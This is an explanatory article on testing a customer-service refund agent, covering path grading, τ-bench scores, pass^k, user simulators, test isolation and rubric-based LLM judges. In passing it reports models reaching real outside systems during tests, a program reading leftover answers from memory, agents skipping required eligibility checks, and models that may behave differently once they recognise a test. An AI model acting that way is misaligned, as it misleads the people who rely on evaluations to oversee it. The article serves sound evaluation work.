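Only the in-order rule that allows extra calls and the forbidden-call rule separate the harmless run from the three faulty ones. The exact-order rule rejects all four runs. The any-order rule accepts an agent that pays first and checks afterwards. The final state is correct in all four runs, so a grader that looks only at the order database would accept them all.

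The partial scores are misleading here. Precision is 1 for the agent that skipped the check and only 0.75 for the one that did everything right but looked up the order twice. (The table lets each reference call match once. If the program instead counts every call that appears somewhere in the reference, the repeated lookup doesn't lower precision.) The share of matching positions comes from *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026), which compares the first call with the first, the second with the second, and so on. By this measure, the harmless run scores half as much as the original transcript, because its extra lookup pushes every later call out of position. In the original transcript, the extra lookup fills the gap left by the missing check.

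### The dispute over grading the path

Anthropic prefers to grade the result, and gives an example of a test that rejected a valid solution. In τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy that got the customer a better outcome, and the benchmark marked it as a failure. *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* (Mullen and Gunderman, 2026), which draws on work on coding agents at Google, also favors checking the result for complex tasks, but favors strict checks for simple tasks with one good solution.

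*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) measured how often automated graders go wrong. Three experts reviewed 496 runs from four tool-calling benchmarks, including BFCL and τ²-bench, and disagreed with the automated verdict on 92 (18.5%). One cause was "trajectory lock-in", where the grader accepts only the path in the reference. The total also includes incorrect reference answers, mistakes by LLM judges and runs that passed when they should have failed, so it doesn't show how many grading errors fixed sequences cause by themselves.

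Incorrect references are a problem for every rule in the table. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) identifies seven of τ²-bench's 50 airline tasks in which the policy was ambiguous and more than one answer was defensible. The benchmark's maintainers independently revised all seven, along with 22 of the others, for the next version, τ³-bench. They changed the customer's instructions or the expected actions but not the policy, so future tasks could have the same ambiguity. If the shop's policy does not state whether the day of delivery counts as one of the 30 days, the shop should settle that in the policy before correcting any test.

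The main argument for grading the path is that an agent can reach the right result by luck. *Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026) calls this a near-miss or latent failure. In one of its examples, a customer asks an airline to cancel a booking and mentions making it that morning. The policy allows cancellation within 24 hours of booking. If the agent cancels without checking the booking time and the customer is telling the truth, the database ends up correct, but the same agent would also cancel the booking for a customer who lied.

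The researchers found such cases using a program that turns a written policy into *guard code*, which looks up the facts that determine whether an action is allowed. They ran the guard code for each call that changed the database and noted what it looked up. They then searched the transcript before that call for the same lookup or another that returned the same information. If they found neither but the final state was correct, they counted a near-miss.

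The evaluation covered six models on the 50 airline tasks in a corrected version of τ²-bench, with four trials per task. Near-misses made up between 8% (Qwen2.5-72B) and 17% (GPT-5-chat) of the runs in which the agent changed the database. These runs include some that ended in the wrong state, so the share among passing runs would be higher. Models that often broke the policy outright did not consistently have more near-misses, which suggests that a team cannot estimate one rate from the other.

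The exact figures call for some caution. The lookup that agents skipped most often was `get_flight_status`, one of two tools the researchers had added to the benchmark, although they also accepted the same information from other tools. The results also depend heavily on the code that searches the transcripts. Code written by Claude Sonnet 4 agreed perfectly with one researcher's labels on about 400 runs, but only 35% to 41% of the near-misses reported by GPT-5.1-Codex's code were real. The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4's code for their main results, but they had chosen it using those same labels.

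*PolicyGuide* (2026) applied a similar method to individual calls and found higher rates. In passing runs on the airline tasks, a plain agent made 25% of its successful database changes without a lookup that the guard code required. In retail, the domain closest to the refund agent, the figure was 48%. A system that guides the agent through the policy reduced these rates to 16% and 35%. In telecom, the rate was zero for every agent, but *PolicyGuide* warns that this test could not distinguish good procedure from bad.

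Path graders can also require unnecessary steps. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) describes a τ²-bench run with a perfect score in which the agent cancelled a booking but did not fetch the record again to confirm the change. AgentPex, the tool that flagged this, compared the run with a plan it had predicted for the task. Fetching the record again would catch a cancellation that failed silently, but an agent that relies on a clear success message has not really broken a rule.

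The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because a team can often expose a lucky run by changing the task. Suppose the customer says the jacket arrived last week, but the database shows that it arrived 41 days ago. An agent that skips `lookup_order` and `check_eligibility` will issue a refund it shouldn't, and a check of the final state will catch the error. But the team has to think of a separate task for each fact an agent might accept without checking, so it will probably miss some. A path rule catches the skipped calls even when the customer is telling the truth. The shop has less need for either the extra tasks or the path rule if `issue_refund` runs the eligibility check itself.

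### Partial orders and forbidden calls

A *partial order* fixes the order of some calls and leaves the others free. To issue one refund, the agent must call `lookup_order`, then `check_eligibility`, then `issue_refund`. If a customer returns items from two purchases, the agent must follow this sequence for each purchase but can interleave the two sequences. There are 20 ways to do this (6! / (3! × 3!)), and an exact-order rule would accept only one.

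Policies often contain such rules already. *Willful Disobedience* extracts rules from the τ²-bench airline policy, including one that requires the agent to call the transfer tool before telling the customer about the transfer. The refund agent could have the same rule for `escalate`, so that it never announces a transfer it has not made.

For many tasks, a short list of required and forbidden calls is enough. Mullen and Gunderman's sample test gives an agent a question about the weather in Mountain View and checks only that its tool calls include web search. Requiring a specific call can still be too rigid if the agent can get the same information another way. If the shop later added eligibility to the output of `lookup_order`, a rule requiring `check_eligibility` would fail agents that got the information from `lookup_order`. It is better to list every tool that provides the information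 and require a call to at least one of them.

Another option is to compare only the calls that change something. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) does this in τ²-bench's airline domain, where the policy document includes two warnings that the booking system does not enforce its own cancellation rules. The comparison ignores lookups and the order of calls. It puts names and arguments in a standard form and flags a run if the agent made any change that isn't in the reference. For the refund agent, this would flag an improper refund that the agent later reversed. But it would accept all four runs in the table, because each contains exactly one correct refund. A shop using this check would still need the rule against refunds before an "eligible" result.

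### How closely judges reproduce a programmatic check

Some teams have an LLM judge grade tool calls, often because they have no reference. Verma and colleagues built *AgentJudgeBench* to measure how closely such judges agree with a program that has a reference. They generated 3,808 synthetic tasks in 15 business domains. Each task offers 8 to 19 tools and needs two to five calls, which depend on each other in patterns ranging from a simple chain to branches that split and rejoin. The researchers then reworded each task into easy, medium and hard versions. The harder versions have vaguer requests but the same correct calls.

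Five models produced tool calls for these tasks, and the program scored them on four measures. The first two compare the set of tools called with the set in the reference. One penalises missing and extra tools, and the other penalises only missing ones. The third measure is the share of positions in the sequence that match the reference, and the fourth checks whether each call has the right argument names. Six judges scored the same outputs on the same measures as 0, 0.5 or 1, once with the reference and once without. Agreement on each measure for each task is 1 − |*p* − *j*|, where *p* is the program's score and *j* is the judge's, and these values are averaged over all measures and tasks.

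The table gives each judge's agreement with the program in percent, as a plain average of Verma and colleagues' results for the five models.

| Judge | Easy, with reference | Easy, without | Hard, with reference | Hard, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 92.3 | 90.6 | 82.8 | 78.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 91.4 | 90.4 | 82.7 | 78.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 86.5 | 89.6 | 80.9 | 77.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.4 | 91.0 | 80.8 | 79.7 |
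| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 89.8 | 90.7 | 80.2 | 78.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.1 | 90.7 | 78.0 | 78.7 |

On hard tasks, the judges did up to 4.6 points worse without the reference, though Gemini 2.5 Pro did slightly better. All six scored within two points of each other on these tasks without it, even though they differ greatly in size. On easy tasks, four of the six agreed more closely with the program without a reference.

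Verma and colleagues interpret this convergence as a limit that larger judges can't exceed, but their measure of agreement makes that hard to establish. They instructed judges working without a reference to start from a score of 1. A judge that always gave 1 would have an agreement of exactly *p*, the agent's own score, so it would look accurate whenever the agent did well. When the researchers changed the starting score to 0.5, agreement on hard tasks rose by 4.1 and 5.6 points for the two weakest models' outputs and by at most one point for the others. The small loss without a reference therefore doesn't show that judges don't need one. Agreement on hard tasks also varied from 69% to 85% depending on which model produced the calls.

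It is also uncertain why a reference sometimes makes judges perform worse. Verma and colleagues suggest that stronger judges follow the order of calls in the reference too closely and mark down valid alternatives. To test this, they gave judges a reference from an unrelated task. If Gemini had been following the reference closely, its agreement should have dropped sharply, but it was the same as with the correct reference on medium and hard tasks and 1.8 points higher on easy ones.

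The program is an imperfect standard. One person reviewed 120 of the hard tasks and agreed with 92.7% of its scores. Agreement was lowest for arguments, at 82.5%, because the program penalised optional extra arguments that the reviewer considered fine. When the reviewer's scores replaced the program's as the standard, QwQ-32B fell from first place to fourth and GPT-OSS-120B came first.

More importantly for the refund agent, the program compares the names of arguments but not their values. It would give full marks to a refund of 800 dollars instead of 80, or to one for order 1024 instead of 1042. A judge that noticed the mistake and correctly gave a low score would have lower measured agreement with the program. *AgentJudgeBench* therefore gives little indication of how well judges catch wrong values. A team that has a reference can use ordinary code to compare the order number and the amount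 exactly, so it doesn't need a judge to check either.

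## Multi-turn tests with simulated users and final-state checks

Comparing tool calls with a reference works best when the test supplies the customer's whole request. Real customers leave out the order number, misunderstand questions and argue when told no, and the agent has to handle this. An end-to-end test therefore runs a complete conversation, with a second language model playing the customer, and then checks what the agent changed in the database. Such tests usually follow *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark from Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents.

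### How a trial runs

Before each trial, the evaluation harness *seeds* a test database, meaning it fills the database with known contents. The τ-bench retail database holds 500 users, 50 products and 1,000 orders. The agent receives a policy document it must follow and tools that read or change these records. The tools enforce some of the rules, for example by rejecting a payment method the customer doesn't have, but the agent must follow the others on its own.

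The model playing the customer, called a *user simulator*, receives a hidden script with an identity, a goal and some preferences. In one τ-bench task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items. If only one of these is possible, the customer prefers whichever saves more money. In the script, the customer is also "in debt and sad today, but very brief". The simulator sees the agent's messages but not its tool calls, and it ends the conversation by sending a stop marker.

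The harness then grades the trial. OpenRouter, a company that routes requests to many model providers, explains the procedure in *τ²-Bench*, a page reporting its own airline results. The grader runs the reference tool calls on a fresh copy of the database and compares the result with the database the agent left behind. It also searches the agent's messages for facts the customer needed, such as the total saved. A trial scores 1 if both checks pass and 0 otherwise. The agent can phrase its messages freely and make any lookups.

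For the late return, the shop would seed the database with order 1042, delivered 41 days before a fixed test date. The simulator's script could describe a customer who wants a refund because the jacket doesn't suit them, gives the order number only when asked, and accepts a refusal. The correct final state has no refund, no escalation and no change to any other order. The script needs the instruction to accept a refusal because the simulator might otherwise accept the decision in one trial and dispute it in the next. The shop's policy sends disputes to staff, so the task would then have two correct final states, and the check might fail the agent because of the simulator's behavior.

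To remove such ambiguities, Yao and colleagues wrote a first version of each script, ran an agent on it, read the transcript and revised the script until they were certain that only one outcome was possible. They also ran every retail task more than 40 times and examined those that the agent rarely or never solved. The test date needs similar care. The faulty tasks that Princeton's *Benchmark* page excludes from its cleaned-up airline set include some with dates in the past, which made the requested actions impossible. If the shop's harness used today's date instead of a fixed one, a jacket delivered 20 days ago would become a late return within two weeks.

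### The benchmark's later versions and current scores

In the original benchmark, only the agent can change anything. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) adds a telecom domain where the simulated customer has tools too. The agent can enable roaming on the customer's line, but only the customer can turn off airplane mode on a mock phone. A program builds the tasks from small faults, each with functions that create it, repair it and test whether it is gone. The program also checks that the full repair solves the task and that the task stays unsolved until every step is done. It generated 2,285 tasks, and the benchmark uses 114 of them.

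Barres and colleagues also ran the telecom tasks without a simulated customer, giving the agent control of all the tools. Success rates were around 20 percentage points lower when the agent had to guide a customer. The shop could make a similar comparison by giving the refund agent all the facts in the first message. An agent that passes this version but fails the conversation probably understands the policy and has trouble getting information from the customer.

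The current version is τ³-bench, whose release Barres dates to 18 March 2026. According to Sierra's *τ³-Bench*, it adds live voice conversations and a banking domain to the corrected older tasks. In the banking tasks, which Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026) designed, the agent must search 698 documents for the relevant rules before it acts. GPT-5.2, the best model at release, solved about 25% of them. Giving models the exact documents they needed raised the figure only to about 40%, so searching was not the only difficulty. By May the best score was 37.4%, and Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* now lists Qwen3.8 Max first with 51.3%.

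The older domains leave less room for improvement. The best score on Artificial Analysis' *τ²-Bench Telecom Benchmark* is 99.1%. On the airline tasks, GPT-5.1 led OpenRouter's ranking with 80.0% on 20 November 2026. The top 20 entries are within 3.3 points of each other, and repeated runs of one entry often vary by more than 2 points, so their order means little. These scores can help the shop choose a model, but whether its agent is fit to release depends on the shop's own policy, tools and prompts, so the shop needs to write its own tasks in the same format.

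### pass@k and pass^k

An average success rate doesn't show whether an agent succeeds reliably on each task or only sometimes. Two measures describe this: *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of *k* trials of a task succeeds, and *pass^k* (read "pass hat k"), the chance that all *k* succeed. Anthropic recommends pass@k for tools where one success is enough, such as a coding agent that can try several solutions, and pass^k for agents that customers rely on every time. A shop's customer has only one conversation, so pass^k is more useful for the refund agent.

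Suppose a team runs *n* trials of a task and *c* of them succeed. Yao and colleagues give these estimates for that task:

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*, which is 0 if *b* is larger than *a*. The number of trials *n* must be at least *k*. The second formula calculates the share of all possible groups of *k* trials in which every trial succeeded. If the task's true success rate is *p*, each group has a *p*<sup>*k*</sup> chance of containing only successes, so the estimate is right on average.

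Suppose the refund agent passes three of four trials. There are four possible groups of three trials, and only one contains no failure, so the estimate of pass^3 is 25%. Every group contains a success, so the estimate of pass@3 is 100%. Cubing the observed 75% pass rate would give 42% for pass^3, but with so few trials, that method overestimates pass^3 on average.

A suite's pass^k score is the average of its tasks' pass^k estimates. Anthropic illustrates pass^k with an agent that succeeds in 75% of trials and therefore passes three in a row 42% of the time (0.75<sup>3</sup>). That calculation is correct only for a single task or for a suite whose tasks all have the same success rate. If half the tasks have a success rate of 100% and half have 50%, the mean is still 75%, but pass^3 is (1 + 0.5<sup>3</sup>) / 2, or 56%.

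| Success rates of the tasks | Mean | pass@3 | pass^3 | Mean cubed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 75% | 75% | 98% | 42% | 42% |
| Half 100%, half 50% | 75% | 94% | 56% | 42% |
| Three quarters 100%, one quarter 0% | 75% | 75% | 75% | 42% |

The cubed mean, 42% in every row, is the chance that the agent correctly serves three customers who each bring a request drawn at random from the suite. The value of pass^3 is the chance that it correctly serves three customers who all bring the same randomly drawn request. The two differ because a request that the agent always handles correctly succeeds for all three customers, and one that it never handles correctly fails for all three.

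Comparing the mean success rate with pass^k therefore helps a team see whether failures are concentrated in certain tasks or spread evenly. GPT-4o solved about 61% of the τ-bench retail tasks on a single trial, and its pass^8 was about 25%. If every task had had a 61% success rate, pass^8 would have been only 2%, so GPT-4o must have been very reliable on a good share of the tasks and much worse on others. The shop should look at the tasks with low success rates individually, because a task that always fails usually needs a different fix from one that fails one time in five. Anthropic says that when a frontier model fails a task in every one of many trials, the task itself is usually broken.

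### How simulated customers differ from people

All these figures depend on the simulator. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (*Lost in Simulation*, 2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent on all 115 τ-bench retail tasks and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent's success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. If the shop upgraded its simulator between two releases, the shop could mistake a difference of that size for an improvement in the refund agent. It should keep the simulator and its prompt fixed while comparing versions, and rerun the old agent whenever it changes either.

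A fixed simulator makes scores comparable, but they can still be too high. For *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customers in all 165 τ-bench tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of these conversations. It did better with most general-purpose models playing the customer, succeeding in up to 77.8%.

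Differences between the transcripts may explain this. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of those from GPT-4o as a simulator. People were polite in 15% of their messages and GPT-4o in 49%, and people complained more. Simulators also tended to give their name, email address and order number all at once, where a person might just ask for help with a return. An agent that never asks for a missing order number, or that gives in to an angry customer, could easily pass a test with such a simulator. However, the participants were paid to play a part, and customers with their own money at stake may behave differently from both the participants and the simulators.

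Simulators can also make tasks look too hard. Seshadri and colleagues chose 18 retail tasks on which GPT-4o's success rate with a simulated customer ranged from 0% to 100% and averaged 50%. With participants in the United States, the agent averaged 45.2%, but the gap was larger within some groups of tasks. It succeeded 30.8% of the time on the tasks it had always failed in simulation, and 39.0% of the time on those it had passed in 60% of simulated runs. Part of the first difference is probably chance, because the researchers grouped the tasks by the same five simulated runs that they compared with people. If the agent had failed a task all five times by bad luck, it would tend to do better on that task with any customer.

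The agent's success also varied with the customer's dialect, from 50.6% of conversations with speakers of Standard American English to 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the figures were 52.1% and 33.4%, though the latter group had only 22 participants. Simulated success rates were also further from the real ones for speakers of African American Vernacular English. GPT-4o is an old model, and the gap may be different for current agents, but a shop whose simulated customers all write the same polite standard English could not detect it.

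Making a simulator more realistic is difficult. Zhou, Sun and colleagues wrote a prompt for GPT-5-mini based on their findings and tried it on 50 tasks. Some features of its messages became more like people's, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on their 100-point index. The best simulator scored 76.0, while people compared with other people scored 92.7. Another option is to train a model on real conversations. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, reports that this substantially lowers assistants' apparent performance and exposes weaknesses that don't appear with cooperative simulators. But a low success rate doesn't prove that a simulator is realistic. Zhou, Sun and colleagues also saw lower success rates with four specialised simulators, below the rate with people, and attribute this to the simulators' trouble following complex instructions.

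Testing whether a simulator is good enough is also hard. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) planted ten faults in a simulator, one at a time. In some, the simulated user stopped too early, revealed every requirement at the start or approved broken work. In another, it favored one agent by excusing its errors. The researchers applied four existing sets of quality measures to see whether any score fell. Three sets detected five or six of the faults, and the fourth, which they adapted from *Mind the Sim2Real Gap*, detected none. No set detected the favoritism. The researchers' own measures detected all ten faults, but they chose both the faults and the measures. Their tasks also involved building things like apps and documents rather than customer service.

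A simulated user can skew a comparison between two agents if it helps one more than the other. The simulator in a τ-bench trial doesn't grade the agent, but it can help by volunteering information or pointing out a mistake. The shop could run both agents with simulators from two different companies and check that the same agent wins each time. Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds.

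A simulator can also ruin individual trials. Barres and colleagues found a simulator error rate of 40% in the retail domain, including critical errors at 12%. In telecom, where the simulator can read the phone's state instead of making it up, the rates were 16% and 6%. OpenRouter reports simulators that end the conversation before the agent has finished, reveal their hidden script, or keep a stuck agent going until the 200-step limit. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a test of agents that work with images, one LLM judge assesses the agent and another checks whether the simulated user behaved coherently. A team that discards trials with a faulty simulator has to examine successful trials as well as failed ones, because removing only failures raises the score.

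### When the state check is wrong

A state check can also give the wrong result after a faultless conversation, partly because it usually accepts only one final state. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 failed a τ²-bench trial because the flight-booking loophole it found led to a state that the reference didn't include.

The refund agent could find a loophole too. It might tell the customer with the late jacket that disputing the decision would bring in a member of staff. The customer then disputes it and the agent escalates, as the policy requires. The database now contains an escalation that the reference lacks, so the check fails the trial. This is a false fail only if the shop wants its agent to give such advice, in which case the check should accept both final states. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) recommends that the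 reference include every state a successful agent could reach. It also recommends checking records the task doesn't concern, which would expose a refund on someone else's order.

An agent can pass some tasks by doing nothing. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that returns only empty responses passes 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks, while an agent based on GPT-4o passes 35%. In many of these tasks, the customer asks for something the policy forbids, so the database should stay unchanged. OpenRouter describes the same weakness in τ²-bench's airline tasks, where the grader never checks for the refusal that the task files require.

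This inflates overall scores. If an idle agent passes 38% of a suite's tasks, an agent that scores 80% may have solved only 42 of every 62 tasks that required a change, or about 68%. The shop can find such tasks by running an idle agent through its own suite. The late-return task will be one of them, so it also needs a tool-call check and a grader for the reply.

Searching the agent's messages for required facts can also produce wrong grades. OpenRouter gives the example of a grader that searches for "23553" and fails an agent for telling the customer the saving is "$23,552.50". For an eligible jacket, a search for "80" would reject "eighty dollars" but accept "I can't refund the $80". Zhu and colleagues warn about both equivalent wordings and negation.

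A correct database can also leave the customer dissatisfied. Zhou, Sun and colleagues asked the people who had played the customers whether the agent had succeeded. They said yes in 70.6% of the conversations that the automatic check had failed, and called the result a failure or only a partial success in 33% of those that the check had passed. The check was not always wrong when they disagreed, because customers can't see the database and may be pleased with a refund that the policy forbids. Princeton also listed known faults in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks. But the disagreement is too large to ignore, and a shop that cares how customers feel about a refusal has to measure that separately. Im (2026) found in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* that LLM judges that read the transcript often disagree with state checks too.

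### Separating trials from each other

Every trial should start from a fresh copy of the seeded database. Leftover orders caused tests to fail for Zhang and colleagues, but leftover records can also cause false passes. Suppose the agent correctly refunds the 20-day-old jacket in its first trial and the harness doesn't reset the database. If the agent wrongly tells the customer in the second trial that the return is too late, the state check still passes because the database contains the refund from the first trial.

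This would also distort pass^k, whose estimate assumes independent trials. One early success could make all the later trials pass, and the agent would appear perfectly reliable. With the late return, one forbidden refund could instead make every later trial fail. The same problem arises when several trials run at once on a shared database, so each trial needs its own copy.

Zhu and colleagues also advise keeping the correct answers where the agent can't reach them. In KernelBench, a test of code for graphics processors, the harness left the correct results in the processor's memory, and a program could get them by reading beyond its own data. The refund agent has far less freedom than a program, but it could still see the answer if `lookup_order` returned the whole record, including a field such as "expected_result" that a tester had added for convenience.

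### Separating the test from the real world

Trials also need to be isolated from real systems. In 2026, Anthropic disclosed that models under test had acted on real outside systems, and it suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. A shop should assume that it could make the same mistake.

Two of the refund agent's tools have effects outside the database. In production, `issue_refund` instructs a payment company to send money, and `escalate` puts a case in front of staff. A test that accidentally used the production settings could pay out hundreds of refunds in one night. Telling the agent that it is in a simulation doesn't prevent this. The test environment is safer if it has no production passwords and all its network connections are blocked except the one to the model. A call to a misconfigured tool then fails with an error, and no money is sent. The seeded records should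 contain invented customers, so that a stray confirmation email can't reach a real customer.

Isolation also makes results easier to reproduce. Zhu and colleagues recommend freezing the whole environment and advise against tests that depend on live websites, because their content changes. But a frozen copy, like any mock, can stop matching the real system.

### When a model recognises the test

A capable model could infer that it is in an isolated test environment from clues such as customers who have example.com email addresses, write long and polite messages, and always raise an awkward point of policy. It might then behave differently than it would with a real customer. Its score will be too high if it follows the rules more carefully under test, or too low if it treats refunds casually because it assumes the money isn't real.

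Running more trials doesn't solve this problem, because all the trials contain similar clues. It would only make pass^k a more precise estimate of how the agent behaves in tests. Tasks from public benchmarks may also be in a model's training data. OpenRouter acknowledges this, but argues that it inflates scores less than on question-and-answer tests, because the agent still has to carry out each step correctly. That is a reasonable argument about ability, but a model that remembers a task could still recognise it as a test.

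The shop can remove the most obvious clues by using realistic names and addresses and by basing the simulator's opening messages on real ones. Including many routine requests would make the difficult ones less conspicuous. The team can also search transcripts for remarks about being in a test, and should treat any trial that contains one as weak evidence of how the agent will behave after release. Finding no such remarks proves little, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

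A more direct approach compares the agent's behaviour in simulation with its behaviour in a shadow test. If the agent skips `check_eligibility` in 1% of simulated conversations but 5% of similar real ones, the simulated results are too optimistic, whatever the reason. The comparison works best early in a conversation because the real customer was answering the old version of the agent. Once the new version replies differently, the customer's next message may no longer fit. The agent could also recognise that it is being tested if the dummy `issue_refund` responds differently from the real tool.

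Recognition matters less for rules that the shop has put into code, which apply whether or not the model thinks the customer is real.

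## Grading with a rubric and an LLM judge

A state check doesn't measure whether the agent gave the customer the right reason or stayed polite, so the late-return task also needs an LLM judge to grade the reply. The team has to test that judge before trusting its verdicts.

### What a judge receives and returns

The simplest judge receives only the customer's message and the agent's reply. It can assess the tone, but it can't check a claim that the jacket arrived 41 days ago. With the full transcript, it can compare that claim with the output of `lookup_order`. It also needs the shop's return policy, or it may assume a typical one. A list of database changes would reveal when an agent politely refused a refund but issued it anyway. A reference answer shows the judge what a good reply contains, although the judge may then mark down good replies that differ from it.

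Google's tutorial *From vibe checks to data-driven Agent Evaluation* gives different inputs to different judges. One compares the final answer with a reference. Another assesses tool use without a reference, but receives the agent's instructions and list of tools, which show what the agent could have done. A third splits the reply into separate claims and reports the percentage that the tool results support. A reply with nine true statements and one false promise of a refund would score 90% on this measure, so the shop should check for false promises separately.

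Longer inputs seem to make judging harder. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 2,458 yes-or-no criteria that people had labelled. Some criteria applied to research reports averaging 7,100 tokens (word fragments), and the others to transcripts of coding agents averaging 49,400. Judges were scored on *balanced accuracy*, the average of their success rates on met and unmet criteria, which is 50% for random guessing. The top scores were 94.7% on the reports and 89.4% on the transcripts. The human labellers averaged 94.5% and 90.5% against the final labels, which they had helped to determine. A refund conversation is usually much shorter than a coding transcript, but the shop can't assume that its judge will do as well as the best ones in this study.

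A judge usually returns a verdict on each criterion and a short explanation, which can help a developer find the relevant message. But Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) warn in *Autorubric*, a paper on software for grading with rubrics, that such explanations are written after the fact and don't replace human review.

Some newer judges, called *decision models*, return only a probability for each permitted answer. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared two of them with inexpensive LLM judges on essays, exam answers and chatbot conversations. The LLM judges cost 16 to 357 times as much, but each decision model was significantly less accurate in at most 6 of 27 comparisons. The study did not include agent transcripts.

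### Yes-or-no criteria, scales and comparisons

A judge can answer yes or no to each criterion or score it, for example from 1 to 5. Yes-or-no answers suit a release gate, which has to turn any score into a pass or a fail. They also tend to be more consistent. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) found that judges agreed with people about 20 percentage points more when criteria had two levels than when a third level gave partial credit. Part of that gain comes from having fewer options, which leaves less room for disagreement.

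Scores are more useful for qualities that vary by degree. On four graded criteria for chatbot replies, the judge in Rao and Callison-Burch's *Autorubric* matched the reference score exactly in 38% to 58% of cases and came within one level in 85% to 93%. A shop could use such scores to track the agent's tone from version to version. A short scale seems better for this, since *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared several scales and found that models' scores agreed with people's most on 0–5 and least on 0–10.

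In a *pairwise comparison*, the judge reads two replies and picks the better one. This can help a team choose between two drafts of a prompt, but it doesn't show that either reply is acceptable, since both might promise the customer a refund that the shop doesn't owe.

When comparing two responses, judges also tend to pick a winner even if there is no real difference. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) tested four open models on pairs of responses that followed their instructions equally well. The models gave both responses the same score in 85% to 93% of cases when scoring them one at a time, but called a tie in only 2% to 7% when comparing them directly. In another experiment, rewriting the losing response to sound more confident, wordy or flattering reversed 35% of the pairwise verdicts but only 9% of those based on single scores. These models are now old,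 but the results are a good reason to grade each response alone when deciding on a release.

### A rubric for the late return

For the jacket delivered 41 days ago, the shop might start with a rubric of four criteria. The rubric can leave out the tool calls and the database, because code checks them more reliably than an LLM judge does.

| Criterion | The judge answers "met" if |
|---|---|
| Correct reason | the agent tells the customer that the 30-day return window has closed |
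| No false promise | no message states or implies that the shop has refunded or will refund the customer |
| Supported facts | every date and amount the agent gives for order 1042 matches a tool result |
| Politeness | the agent refuses politely |

The last criterion is too vague. Anthropic suggests that two experts should independently reach the same verdict on a good task, and applies the same standard to a judge's criteria. If the agent writes, "Unfortunately, this order is no longer eligible for a return," one member of staff might call that polite and another curt.

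The team might next try "The agent shows empathy and explains the decision." This criterion combines two conditions, so graders may disagree about a reply that meets only one. The rubric already covers the explanation, so the team can drop that part. "Shows empathy" is still unclear, because graders may disagree on whether "I understand your frustration" counts when the customer has expressed none.

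It helps to ask staff which refusals they would fail, and why. Suppose they object to replies that ignore what the customer said and replies that blame the customer. The team can then replace the vague criterion with two specific ones:

- **Acknowledgement.** In or before the refusal, the agent refers to the customer's reason for returning the jacket, in any wording. A general apology is not enough.
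- **No blame.** No message says that the customer should have acted sooner, read the policy or chosen more carefully. Stating the delivery date and the deadline is not blame.

The reply "I'm sorry the jacket didn't suit you, but it arrived 41 days ago and our return window is 30 days" meets both criteria. "Sorry for the inconvenience, but you had 30 days" fails the first, and staff may still disagree about whether it meets the second. The team should settle that case and add it to the rubric as an example.

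The two new criteria are narrower than politeness, so a sarcastic reply could meet both. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026), a set of questions for documenting LLM judges, advises teams to record what their criteria miss.

LLM judges can misapply even clearly worded criteria. Peng and colleagues found that judges accepted partial evidence as full compliance or added requirements that weren't in the criterion. In one case, a criterion required the agent to write in Chinese, but the judge passed an English reply because the user had written in English.

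### One criterion at a time, and the "unknown" option

When a judge scores the whole rubric at once, its score on one criterion may affect its score on another. For example, it may mark a reply as factually wrong because the reply is rude. Anthropic therefore recommends a separate judge for each criterion. This multiplies the number of model calls, though the cost rises by a smaller factor.

The benefit of grading criteria separately seems to depend on the material. In the decision-model study, grading the whole rubric at once didn't change the main conclusions. Peng and colleagues saw small and mixed effects on research reports but large losses in accuracy on coding transcripts, where the evidence is scattered over many steps. With five criteria per call, five of their six judges lost between about 20 and 35 points of balanced accuracy. These figures are uncertain because the test used a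 fifth of the benchmark, which would include only about 30 unmet criteria from coding transcripts. For a short refund conversation, the shop could try both methods on its own labelled examples and use the cheaper one if the results are similar.

Anthropic also advises letting the judge answer "unknown" when it lacks the information to decide. If the harness has cut off the end of a long transcript, for instance, the judge can't rule out a false promise in the missing part. A separate "not applicable" answer is useful when the customer never gave a reason for the return, so the agent had nothing to acknowledge.

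The team has to decide how "unknown" answers affect the score. *Autorubric* can skip the criterion, score it as zero, give partial credit or fail it. Suppose a judge marks a criterion as met in 80 transcripts, unmet in 10 and unknown in 10. The pass rate is 89% if the team skips the unknowns and 80% if it counts them as failures.

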